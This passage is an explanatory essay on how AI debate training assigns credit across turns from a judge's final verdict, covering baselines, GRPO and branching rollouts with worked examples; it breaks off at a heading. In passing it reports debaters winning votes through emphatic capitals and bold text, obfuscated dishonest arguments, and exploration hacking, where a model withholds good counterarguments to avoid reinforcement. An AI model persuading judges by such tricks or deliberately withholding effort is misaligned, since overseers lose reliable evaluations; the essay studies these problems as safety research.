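# Final verdicts and credit assignment across turns in AI debate training

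## What does it mean to train debaters on one final verdict?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that their supervisors can't answer or check without help. Two AI debaters argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debaters so that they win more often. (In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, and whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely.) The judge can be a person or another AI model, and is usually weaker than the debaters. The hope is that a judge who couldn't have produced the answer can still tell who won the argument about it.

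Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, though many people know it as a way to use finished ones. They note that after training, the debaters' opening answers are enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about training runs at Google DeepMind, likewise keep only the first debater's first answer and discard everything after it. So the later turns matter because they affect the reward, which shapes the model that writes the next opening answer.

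### The game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A turn is one complete message by one debater and may contain several separable steps of reasoning. At the end, the judge reads the question, the answers and all the statements, and picks a winner. Nobody assigns sides, so both debaters may defend the same answer. Each tries to maximise its probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one debater's win is the other's loss.

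Newer versions often give the two debaters different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, is the critic, who attacks it. In a longer variant, Alice then rebuts Bob's critique. Both debaters reason privately before writing their messages, and the judge sees only the messages. The judge is a smaller Gemini model whose weights stay frozen.

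The judge votes eight times, independently, on the same transcript. Alice's reward r is the fraction of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. Penalties for overlong or badly formatted messages are not included in this sum. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the game zero-sum without changing the incentives. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy without changing what it measures, because Alice's expected share of the votes equals the probability that any one vote goes to her.

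The judge gives a single number at the end of the debate, however long it is. In the three-turn variant, Alice's rebuttal receives the same reward as her solution. The reward doesn't distinguish a sound solution from a bad one that the judge accepted because of a clever rebuttal.

Alice and Bob are also the same model, given two different prompts and trained by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues favored this arrangement, called self-play, for two reasons. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute, and sharing weights keeps the two roughly matched. The difficulty also rises automatically, because an early Alice only has to beat a weak Bob, and Bob has to improve as she does. However, the same weights must learn both to attack flawed arguments and to defend them, and Kenton and colleagues warn that learning one role may interfere with learning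 the other.

### Why so much hangs on refutation

The case that debate rewards honesty rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, a debater who opens with a false answer should expect to be refuted and to lose. A refutation here is a message that shows a real flaw in the debater's case, one that changes the outcome.

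Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her claim about the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it the same way, and they repeat this until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range up to 2ⁿ this takes about n rounds. Bob only has to identify a wrong count in each round, and never has to establish the right total.

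With one message each, the formal version is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

where q is the question, x is Alice's message, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge, with output 1 when Alice wins. Alice has a winning opening only if no reply by Bob defeats it. Irving and colleagues show that if the alternation runs for more turns (a number polynomial in the size of the question), a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes optimal play.

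The formula's "for all y" is awkward for training. In the theorem, Bob finds a winning reply whenever one exists, but in a training run he samples only a few replies from the distribution his current weights produce. Alice therefore runs little risk of losing with a refutable move until Bob has learned to refute such moves regularly.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The first key claim in this one is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better with a different policy. The later claim that the system is mostly honest applies only at such an equilibrium. If Bob could learn to refute Alice's false proofs but hasn't, the debaters haven't reached equilibrium, and the argument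 for Alice's honesty doesn't apply.

Some false arguments may survive even perfect training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which earlier researchers had identified. The dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of claims that the honest debater can't rebut briefly. In the worst version, as Buhl and colleagues define it, both debaters may know that a flaw exists, but neither has the computing power to find it. Training then has no refutation to reward, and improving the learning algorithm won't help.

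### Feedback on the whole game

The 2018 paper compares debate with amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers into one that the model then trains on. The two have a lot in common, but Irving and colleagues list some differences. One is that feedback in debate is "about the whole game", while feedback in amplification is "per step". They add that "all these features can be adjusted in either direction".

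The remark is brief, and it would be easy to read too much into it. The same sentence gives another difference, that debate uses reinforcement learning and the easiest versions of amplification don't, and the paper doesn't work out what per-step feedback would do to a debater's incentives. It does discuss a related idea, in which a new pair of agents speaks at each step and the judge picks a winner from each pair. An agent speaking late in the debate then has no reason to defend a lie that a different agent told earlier. But each pair is harder to judge than the whole debate. In Go, for example, an amateur can see who won but has a hard time saying which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game laid out.

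That is a good reason to ask the judge for one verdict. The learning algorithm then receives only what the amateur can supply, the result of the game, and must work out from it which moves to encourage.

The paper's own experiment avoided the problem of assigning credit across turns because its debaters didn't learn from verdicts. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. They chose each pixel by tree search, playing out 10,000 simulated continuations per move. This compared candidate moves directly, so the debaters didn't have to infer from one finished game which move had won it. Running 10,000 continuations of every turn would take an enormous amount of computation when each turn is a page of mathematics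 from a large language model.

Training on only a win or loss can also encourage a debater who is behind to gamble. A Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a risky move can raise the chance of winning even if it usually makes the position worse. Irving and colleagues expected losing debaters to take similar risks, either by searching for a subtle argument that might turn out to matter or by bluffing. They suggest a graded score as a possible remedy, though it would require more from the judge.

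### Three ways for a refutation to teach nothing

Suppose Alice keeps offering flawed proofs and a short, checkable refutation exists, but Bob still hardly ever gives that refutation after long training. At least three things could have gone wrong.

Bob may never have tried it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model samples, so a message that never appears in training is never rewarded. Usually the message would be missing because it was improbable to begin with. Buhl and colleagues worry about a deliberate version called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One of their examples is a model that holds back good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them.

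It's also possible that Bob named the flaw and won, but the training update failed to connect the win with that message. This is the credit assignment problem, which is deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward. Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the difficulty as distinguishing lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use tools over many turns, describes the same problem with rewards that arrive only at the end of a long series of decisions, because they don't identify which turns made the right answer more or less likely. Debate adds an opponent who acts between a debater's turns and a judge who may rule differently on the same transcript.

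The remaining possibility is that Bob named the flaw but didn't persuade the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it, and judges often don't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried five pairings of debater and judge models on code and logic tasks. In three of them, debate clearly beat a baseline called consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed. In the other two, it made no difference. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them, and their rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points when the transcript included a critic. The kind of judge may also matter, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference its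 title describes. If the judge isn't persuaded, even perfect credit assignment would only teach Bob, correctly, that naming flaws doesn't help him win.

All of these look alike from outside, because Bob's rate of refutation stays low. Kenton and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained Bob alone on fixed solutions. Trained on the true answers, he learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, so he had the ability. When the reward instead depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. (The task differed a bit from ordinary debate, since Bob also had to speak up for Alice when she was right.) The paper suggests that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clean learning signal or too stubborn to change its first assessment, and the slow learning fits either explanation. Noise makes credit harder to assign, but stubbornness is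 a fault in the judge that better credit assignment won't fix.

A survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), draws a similar boundary. It counts methods as core credit assignment if they change how a signal derived from the outcome is divided among actions, and it treats exploration and evaluator design as related but separate topics. Of the 56 core methods in its corpus, four are for multiple agents.

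This section covers lost credit and how it and the other two failures affect each other. When refutations are rare, training has few chances to credit one. When the judge wavers, debates with a refutation end much like debates without one, so there is less difference to detect. When refutations don't get credit, they stay rare, which is easily mistaken for Bob being unable to find them.

### A four-turn example

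In an invented example, Alice offers a proof with a real flaw (turn 1). Bob critiques the proof (turn 2), Alice rebuts (turn 3), and Bob closes (turn 4). The judge reads all four turns and names a winner, who gets a reward of 1 while the loser gets 0.

In 2% of the critiques he samples, Bob names the flaw. The judge then finds for him 90% of the time. In the other 98% he complains about something else, and the judge finds for him 40% of the time anyway. Half of his closings are emphatic, whatever he wrote in turn 2, and emphasis adds 10 percentage points to his chance of winning. The figures of 90% and 40% are averages over emphatic and plain closings, which gives four kinds of debate:

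| Bob's critique (turn 2) | Bob's closing (turn 4) | Share of debates | Bob's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | Emphatic | 1% | 95% |
| Names the flaw | Plain | 1% | 85% |
| Misses the flaw | Emphatic | 49% | 45% |
| Misses the flaw | Plain | 49% | 35% |

The invented case includes the emphasis because real debaters learn to use it. In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, a Bob limited to 150 words started using bold text and emphatic language, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe him using capitals and demanding that the judge reject Alice's solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The judge in those runs ruled on whether Alice's final answer was correct, so a solution with a bad step could still deserve to win. In the invented case, the flaw invalidates the proof, so Bob should win every time.

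All three failures are possible with these numbers, but credit assignment is the main difficulty. The judge is decent, since naming the flaw raises Bob's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, five times as much as closing emphatically does. Finding the flaw is hard but possible. There is an 85% chance that no critique in a batch of eight names it, but a thousand critiques will contain about twenty that do. Bob wins about 410 of those thousand debates. He named the flaw in about 18 of the wins and closed emphatically in about 230.

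## How does a final verdict reinforce the turn that decided the debate?

The simplest method applies the verdict to every turn the debater wrote, without trying to find the one that decided the debate. If Bob wins, training makes both his critique and his closing more likely, and if he loses, it makes both less likely. This is trajectory-level credit, and it is also common outside debate. The multi-turn algorithm in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the final reward to every response. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 30 turns, and every turn in a task gets the same pass-or-fail result.

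For any single debate this is crude, but over many debates the errors cancel.

### Why copying works on average

Let τ be a complete debate, R(τ) Bob's reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and θ the model's weights. Bob's chance of winning is the sum over all possible debates of each one's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Training needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises Bob's chance of winning fastest. Nobody can add up all possible debates, but the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P, which turns the sum into an average over debates the model actually produces:

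$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a whole debate is a product of the probability of the question and of each message given the transcript before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per message. Terms that don't depend on Bob's weights have a derivative of zero and drop out. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relies on the same step for agents that use tools, where the environment's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's weights. In debate, the environment is a frozen judge plus Alice. What remains is

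$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Bob's turns}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where π(a|h) is the probability that Bob writes message a after transcript h. The same R(τ) multiplies every one of his turns, so copying the verdict is exactly what the formula requires. An update computed this way from sampled debates is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over all the debates Bob might have had equals the true gradient. The cost of trajectory-level credit is noise, and the objective is still Bob's chance of winning.

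It may seem odd that rewarding irrelevant turns does no lasting harm. The reason is that the probabilities of all the messages Bob could write add up to one, and the derivative of one is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0$$

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, calls this the EGLP lemma. If a turn has no influence on the verdict, Bob wins equally often whatever he writes there, so over many debates the pushes towards each message cancel out. The lemma also lets an algorithm ignore any reward that arrived before an action, which normally removes a lot of noise. This doesn't help in debate because the only reward arrives after the last turn.

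In self-play, Alice and Bob share the same weights. Their rewards always add up to one, so the gradient of the combined reward is zero. The algorithm therefore treats them as separate players and uses each player's reward to weight only the gradient from that player's own turns, as though the other's policy were fixed. This gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve against the current opponent. But each update also changes the opponent, so the two aren't guaranteed to settle into the equilibrium that the argument for honesty depends on.

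### What counts as doing better than expected

With rewards of 1 and 0, a win pushes up the probability of everything Bob wrote and a loss does nothing, which wastes the debates he loses. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, b, so that a win gives a positive advantage and a loss a negative one. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, by the lemma above, as long as b doesn't depend on what Bob writes. *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2026) gives the expected return as a near-optimal choice. Bob wins 41% of his debates in the four-turn example, so with this baseline his advantage is +0.59 for a win and −0.41 for a loss.

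Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from a group of attempts at the same question. For attempt i, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This saves the expense of training a second model to predict rewards. It also departs slightly from the clean derivation. Bob's own result is part of the mean, which in a group of eight shrinks the average push by an eighth but leaves its direction alone. Dividing by σ matters more, because it gives extra weight to questions with lopsided results. One win among seven losses gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each win in an evenly split group gets 1. Strictly, then, the unbiasedness result belongs to the plain version without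 the division.

Debate training also needs a separate group or running average for each role. If Alice's and Bob's rewards are pooled, the mean is always one half, however unfair the game. This hardly matters in the four-turn example, because 41% is close to a half. But if Bob wins 90% of the time, a baseline of a half gives nearly all his messages an advantage of +0.5, good or bad. The average squared advantage, which sets the noise for any choice that doesn't affect the result, is then 0.25, compared with 0.09 if he has his own baseline of 0.9.

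In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore compute GRPO's groups separately for each role. They write that a shared baseline biases the gradients, but that is too strong, because a shared constant adds noise without changing the average gradient.

Even a baseline for each role leaves a problem. If a group consists of eight complete debates on one question, Bob has criticised eight different proofs. He may beat the group's average because Alice happened to write a terrible one. *RTPO* (2026), on training agents over many turns, splits a trajectory's advantage into the turn's own contribution, the effect of the situation that earlier turns created, and the luck of what came later. When the other two parts outweigh the turn's own, the copied advantage can have the wrong sign. (Sampling eight critiques of one fixed proof removes the first of these disturbances, which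 is part of the appeal of branching rollouts.)

Wrong signs are common in the invented example. An emphatic closing raises Bob's chance of winning from 36% to 46%, so its advantage should be positive. But he still loses 54% of the debates in which he closes emphatically, and each of those losses makes emphatic closings less likely. The average update has the right sign only because a win moves the weights further than a loss does, and because plain closings lose even more often.

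### What happened without separate baselines

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested separate baselines in self-play. One language model played both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a trading negotiation. Rewards came only at the end of a game, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the algorithm copied each player's result to all of that player's turns. It kept a running average of past results for each role in each game, giving each new result a weight of 5%, and subtracted that average from the reward. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation.

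Without the role baselines, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and some outputs were little more than the word "bet". Its score fell from 44% to 40% on general reasoning tests and from 35% to 12% on mathematics. With the role baselines, the model kept writing 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and its general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues give inconsistent timings for the collapse, placing it within 100 training steps in one passage and after 200 in another, while the mathematics score fell sharply at around step 150.

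The comparison run had no baseline, but it is still a fair test of separate baselines for each role against a shared one. In a zero-sum game the two players' results always average zero, so a shared baseline would have settled at zero and had no effect.

The collapse also shows how noise can permanently damage a model even when the gradient is correct on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's drift towards degenerate play to the variance of the updates. Plausibly, a run of unlucky updates makes reasoning rare, and then few games contain any reasoning to reward. The average gradient is still correct for the current model, but that model is hard to train back to reasoning. Debate adds noise from an inconsistent judge, which these games don't have.

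Separate baselines don't help when one side wins every time, because Bob's baseline then approaches his reward and every advantage shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues saw this in open-ended bargaining and word games, where the players' results became nearly deterministic and learning stalled. The same can happen in debate. When Kenton and colleagues let Bob write critiques of any length, he won on almost all prompts.

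*Breaking the Impasse* detects the stall, then subtracts a high baseline from whichever outcome is common and a low one from whichever is rare. A small Qwen model trained this way averaged a 32% win rate against three outside models in a negotiation game, compared with 17% under SPIRAL's method. But because the baseline depends on who won, the cancellation in the lemma no longer holds. The method deliberately changes the objective to restore some variety. In debate, it would boost every rare win by the side that usually loses, whether or not the win was deserved.

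### The refutation against the emphatic closing

The four-turn example is simple enough to compute the average update exactly. Treat Bob's critique as a yes-or-no choice. With probability p he names the flaw, and naming it raises his chance of winning by Δ. The model controls the choice through its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p when he names the flaw and −p when he doesn't. If w₁ and w₀ are his chances of winning in the two cases, the expected push on the log-odds is

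$$p(1-p)\,w_1-(1-p)\,p\,w_0=p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

For the refutation, p is 0.02 and Δ is 0.5, which gives 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.0098. For the emphatic closing, p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Naming the flaw helps Bob five times as much as emphasis does, yet training reinforces emphasis about 2.5 times as strongly. Even without noise or misassigned credit, the gradient of Bob's win rate is steeper towards emphasis, because a small change in log-odds alters his behaviour much more when he is undecided than when he almost never does something.

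A thousand debates show where the 0.0098 comes from:

| Bob's critique | Verdict | Debates | Advantage | Push on the refutation's log-odds, per debate | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | Bob wins | 18 | +0.59 | +0.578 | +10.4 |
| Names the flaw | Bob loses | 2 | −0.41 | −0.402 | −0.8 |
| Misses the flaw | Bob wins | 392 | +0.59 | −0.012 | −4.6 |
| Misses the flaw | Bob loses | 588 | −0.41 | +0.008 | +4.8 |

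The total is 9.8, or 0.0098 per debate. The 392 wins in which Bob missed the flaw reinforce missing it, but the 588 losses undo that. Nearly all the useful signal comes from the 18 debates in the top row.

It takes a while to see that signal through the noise. The average of the squared pushes in the table is 0.0064, which after subtracting the square of the mean gives a standard deviation of about 0.080 per debate. Over n debates the standard error of the average is 0.080 divided by the square root of n. For the mean push to be twice its standard error,

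$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.0796}{0.0098}\right)^2\approx 264$$

So Bob needs about 260 debates to detect the refutation's effect with the baseline, and about 720 without it. For the emphatic closing, he needs about 380 with the baseline. The refutation's effect is therefore easier to detect relative to its own noise, but each update moves the refutation less than it moves the closing.

The refutation's disadvantage shrinks as Bob improves. Once he names the flaw in more than about 5% of critiques, p(1 − p)Δ for the refutation exceeds 0.025, and refutation gets a bigger push than emphasis had at the start. If Alice never changed and every update equalled the average one, Bob would learn both but in the wrong order, with emphatic closings rising from 50% to about 80% while refutations rose from 2% to 5%. By the time he named the flaw in half his critiques, about 88% of his closings would be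 emphatic.

That is fairly reassuring about credit assignment in a small, stationary example, but less so about debate, where Alice is learning too. During the long period when Bob mostly learns emphasis, she may change her proofs in ways that make his rare refutation obsolete.

### Idle turns and long messages

So far each choice has had its own log-odds, so updates to the closing could not change the critique. A real model uses the same weights for both, so any noise the verdict adds to one turn's update changes weights that other turns depend on.

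Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn routine if the distribution of final rewards is the same whatever the agent does there, and critical otherwise. A routine turn has a Δ of zero, so its expected contribution to the gradient is zero. But its contribution in any particular trajectory isn't zero, because a win rewards the routine turn along with every other turn. Under their assumptions, the variance of the trajectory-level gradient grows in proportion to the number of routine turns, while the useful signal stays the same.

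In the four-turn example, suppose Bob also makes a fifty-fifty choice that affects nothing, such as whether to open with a greeting, and that its updates change exactly the same weight as the refutation's. The choice's variance is 0.060 per debate, compared with 0.006 for the refutation. Bob then needs about 2,800 debates instead of about 260, and each further choice like this adds another 2,500. Complete overlap is the worst case, and in a large network most choices will overlap only partly.

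Pernot and Retault compare trajectory-level credit with turn-level credit from a perfect value model, which would give every routine turn an advantage of exactly zero. If ρ is the fraction of turns that are critical, turn-level credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ. They tested this in Diluted Doors, a maze-like game. A small transformer has to choose the correct door at a fixed number of points, and between these points it chooses among paths that all lead to equivalent places. Turn-level credit had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of trajectory-level credit when one choice in 51 mattered, and still had 2.3 times the ratio when every choice mattered.

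The effect on learning was much smaller. Trajectory-level credit needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as the other method to reach a 90% success rate when only one choice in 51 mattered, and about the same number when every choice mattered. So a poor signal-to-noise ratio overstates the practical loss, at least in this game. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on real language-model agents.

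Debates are short compared with the tasks these researchers have in mind. Bob writes two turns in the four-turn example and only one in the standard game of Kenton and colleagues. If one of his two turns matters, the 1/√ρ factor is only about 1.4. *Turn-PPO* (2025) objects to uniform credit because turns contribute unequally to the reward. That is true of debate, but with so few turns, uniform credit can't dilute the signal much.

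Noise also arises within a turn, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and every token receives the copied advantage. A critique may consist of a long private calculation, one sentence that identifies the bad step, and some connecting prose. Each arbitrary choice of wording adds noise as an idle turn does, on a smaller scale. For a debater who writes at length, separating critiques from closings may therefore remove only a small part of the noise.

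### What one verdict can tell the learner

A win-or-loss verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the example, Bob wins 41% of the time, so the verdict carries 0.98 bits. Only about 0.016 bits concern whether his refutation named the flaw, because he rarely names it and often wins without doing so. The rest reflects his closing and, mostly, the judge's wavering.

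An average of several votes, like the eight that Kenton and colleagues use, reduces the wavering. Suppose that the percentages in the example describe how often the judge would vote for Bob on the same transcript, and that the votes are independent. The number of debates needed before each mean push is twice its standard error then changes as follows:

| Reward | Naming the flaw | Closing emphatically |
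|---|---|---|
| One vote, no baseline | about 720 | about 650 |
| One vote, Bob's own baseline | about 260 | about 380 |
| Average of eight votes, Bob's own baseline | about 200 | about 55 |
| Average of unlimited votes, Bob's own baseline | about 190 | about 8 |

Extra votes on each debate help Bob learn emphasis far more than they help him learn refutation. Emphasis is common but has a small effect, which is hidden mainly by variation in the judge's votes. Refutation has a large effect that one vote usually reveals, but Bob has too few examples of it. Even with unlimited votes, he needs about 190 debates, in which he would name the flaw only about four times. A more precise reward therefore reveals the effects of small persuasive tricks first.

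If the judge gives the same verdict every time, the last seven of its eight votes add no information. Averaging also can't correct a bias that the votes share, such as a preference for bold text.

A graded reward can also change which debates Bob learns from. If the reward depends only on who won and Bob loses all eight debates in a group, every advantage is zero. With vote shares, a critique that won two of eight votes gets a higher reward than one that won none. This is useful if the two votes were a response to a real flaw. But Kenton and colleagues observed that Bob's quibbles about the wording of a problem occasionally won him some votes, though rarely a majority. A majority verdict would have given him almost no reward for quibbling, whereas averaging the votes gave him a little.

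GRPO's normalisation can magnify such fractions. Suppose Bob wins all eight votes in seven debates and seven of the eight votes in another. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the advantages are the same as if Bob had lost every vote in that last debate.

If a judge's stated confidence in Bob matched how often the judge votes for him, it would work like an average of very many votes. But judges may not be that well calibrated. If the stated number moves for reasons that wouldn't change any votes, Bob is trained to raise the number instead of to win debates. Trajectory-level credit by itself never changes his objective.

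### Refutations that Bob never samples

About 85% of groups of eight (0.98⁸) contain no critique that names the flaw. Each critique in such a group contributes −p times its advantage to the refutation's log-odds. When the baseline is the group mean, the advantages sum to zero, so the group's total effect on the refutation's log-odds is also zero, whichever of the eight debates Bob won.

When Bob names the flaw in only one of the eight debates, the same sum equals that debate's advantage. Everything he learns about refutation from the group then depends on that one critique and its verdict.

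Sampling more critiques raises the odds, as does making Bob's choices more random. But it may be hard to randomise only the turn that needs it. Xu and colleagues tried to encourage more variety in an agent's early turns and less in its late ones, but the adjustment made almost no difference to either, because one set of weights controls all the turns. Similarly, trying to make Bob's critiques more varied might also make his closings more erratic.

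Dividing the verdict's credit better across turns can help Bob learn more from the 15% of groups that contain a refutation, but it can't reinforce a refutation he never sampled. If his chance of naming the flaw were one in a million instead of one in fifty, hardly any group would contain a refutation.

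## Can replaying a debate from one turn show what that turn was worth?

Given the transcript of a written debate up to some point, the same two models can continue from there any number of times, with no memory of how it went before. So to find out what Bob's critique was worth, a training algorithm can restart the debate just before it, have him write a different critique, and check whether the verdict changes.

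The idea is older than language models. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses it to value the steps of a mathematical solution, and traces it to the "vine" variant of TRPO, an earlier algorithm. That variant only works if the environment can return to an intermediate state. Most reinforcement learning environments can't do this, but a language model can by rereading the text up to that point.

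### How branching rollouts work

For a single turn, the procedure has four steps:

1. Play the debate up to that turn and fix the transcript.
2. Sample k versions of the turn from the debater's current policy.
3. Play each version to the end, with both debaters writing their remaining turns as they normally would.
4. Have the judge rule on all k debates, and compare each version's reward with the average reward of the others.

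The comparison estimates the advantage of message a after transcript h:

$$A(h,a)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]$$

The first term is Bob's average reward once he has written a. The second is his average reward from the same position before he has chosen what to write. In the four-turn example, naming the flaw has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.41 = +0.49, and missing it has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.41 = −0.01. With k branches, the estimate for version j is

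$$\hat A_j=R_j-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i\neq j}R_i$$

Both averages are taken over what Bob and Alice would write next with their current weights, and over how the current judge would rule. *From Reasoning to Agentic* stresses that changing the continuation policy or the judge defines a different quantity. The refutation's value of +0.49 is therefore specific to the current Bob, Alice and judge.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimate is unbiased if the transcript records everything that affects what comes next. Most debates meet this condition because the debaters and the judge read only the question and the transcript. If a debater could also reread private reasoning from an earlier turn, the replay would have to restore that reasoning too.

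Matteson (2026) found in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* that feeding a transcript back into a model doesn't exactly restore its internal state, and that this can change the credit estimated for a single token. The problem is probably smaller when a replay starts between turns, since a debater begins each turn by reading the transcript anyway. But even exact replays disagreed with each other on 9–23% of the estimates at close decisions, so a single replay is weak evidence about any one choice.

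### Two speeches at every turn

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used branching rollouts for debate in 2024. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a follow-up after reading both openings. The judge then gave a probability that each side was right.

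In each training debate, one debater was the target. The target wrote two openings and the opponent wrote one, which made two versions of the first turn. In each version, the target then wrote two follow-ups and the opponent wrote one. This took nine speeches and produced four finished debates. A follow-up's score was the judge's confidence in the target at the end of the debate that contained it. An opening's score was the average of that confidence over the two debates that began with it.

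The opening scores are noisier than they look because both debates that follow an opening contain the same follow-up by the opponent. A lucky or unlucky follow-up affects both debates, so averaging doesn't remove its effect. The comparison is cleaner for follow-ups, because the two debates in a pair differ only in the speech being tested.

Each debate gave three pairs of speeches, one of openings and two of follow-ups. With 1,252 questions and each side serving once as the target, that made 7,512 pairs in each of the two iterations. The pairs went into a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Branching was partly a practical necessity because DPO needs that shared prompt.

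Ordinary DPO only uses which speech was better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also used how much better it was. If the two speeches left the judge with confidences C₀ and C₁ in the target, training aimed for a preference of

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0-C_1)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and γ was 7. A gap of 10 percentage points in confidence gives a target of 67%, and a gap of 40 points gives 94%. Ordinary DPO would aim for 100% in both cases, which treats a speech that turned the debate like one that was slightly better by luck.

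They compared four reward forms by training one model with each:

| Reward form | Win rate against ordinary DPO | Win rate against the plain-confidence model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence | not given here | – |
| Logarithm of confidence | 67% | 41% |
| Log-odds of confidence | 71% | 42% |
| Better or worse only (ordinary DPO) | – | not given here |

Plain confidence did slightly better, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael used it for the main runs. The margin over ordinary DPO is the more useful result because it suggests that training should take into account how much a speech affects the verdict.

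After training, the final model beat the model it started from in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, even though nobody had trained the debaters to make the judge accurate. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. The experiments didn't compare branching with copying the verdict to every speech, so we can't tell how much of the 4-point gain came from branching.

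They also trained a separate model for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other. Judges were just as accurate on these as on two-turn debates. Either the follow-ups contained little real refutation, or the refutation didn't help the judge. Training is less likely to have failed to credit useful refutations, because each follow-up pair isolates a single speech, so a refutation that moved the judge would have produced a gap in the judge's confidence. The model would still have had to produce such refutations during training. If 2% of follow-ups contained a decisive one, as in the four-turn example, about 4% of the pairs would include one, or roughly 200 of the 5,008 follow-up pairs in an iteration. Debates about a story are also an unusual test, because a well-chosen quotation in the opening may settle the question before any refutation is needed.

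### One random turn at a time

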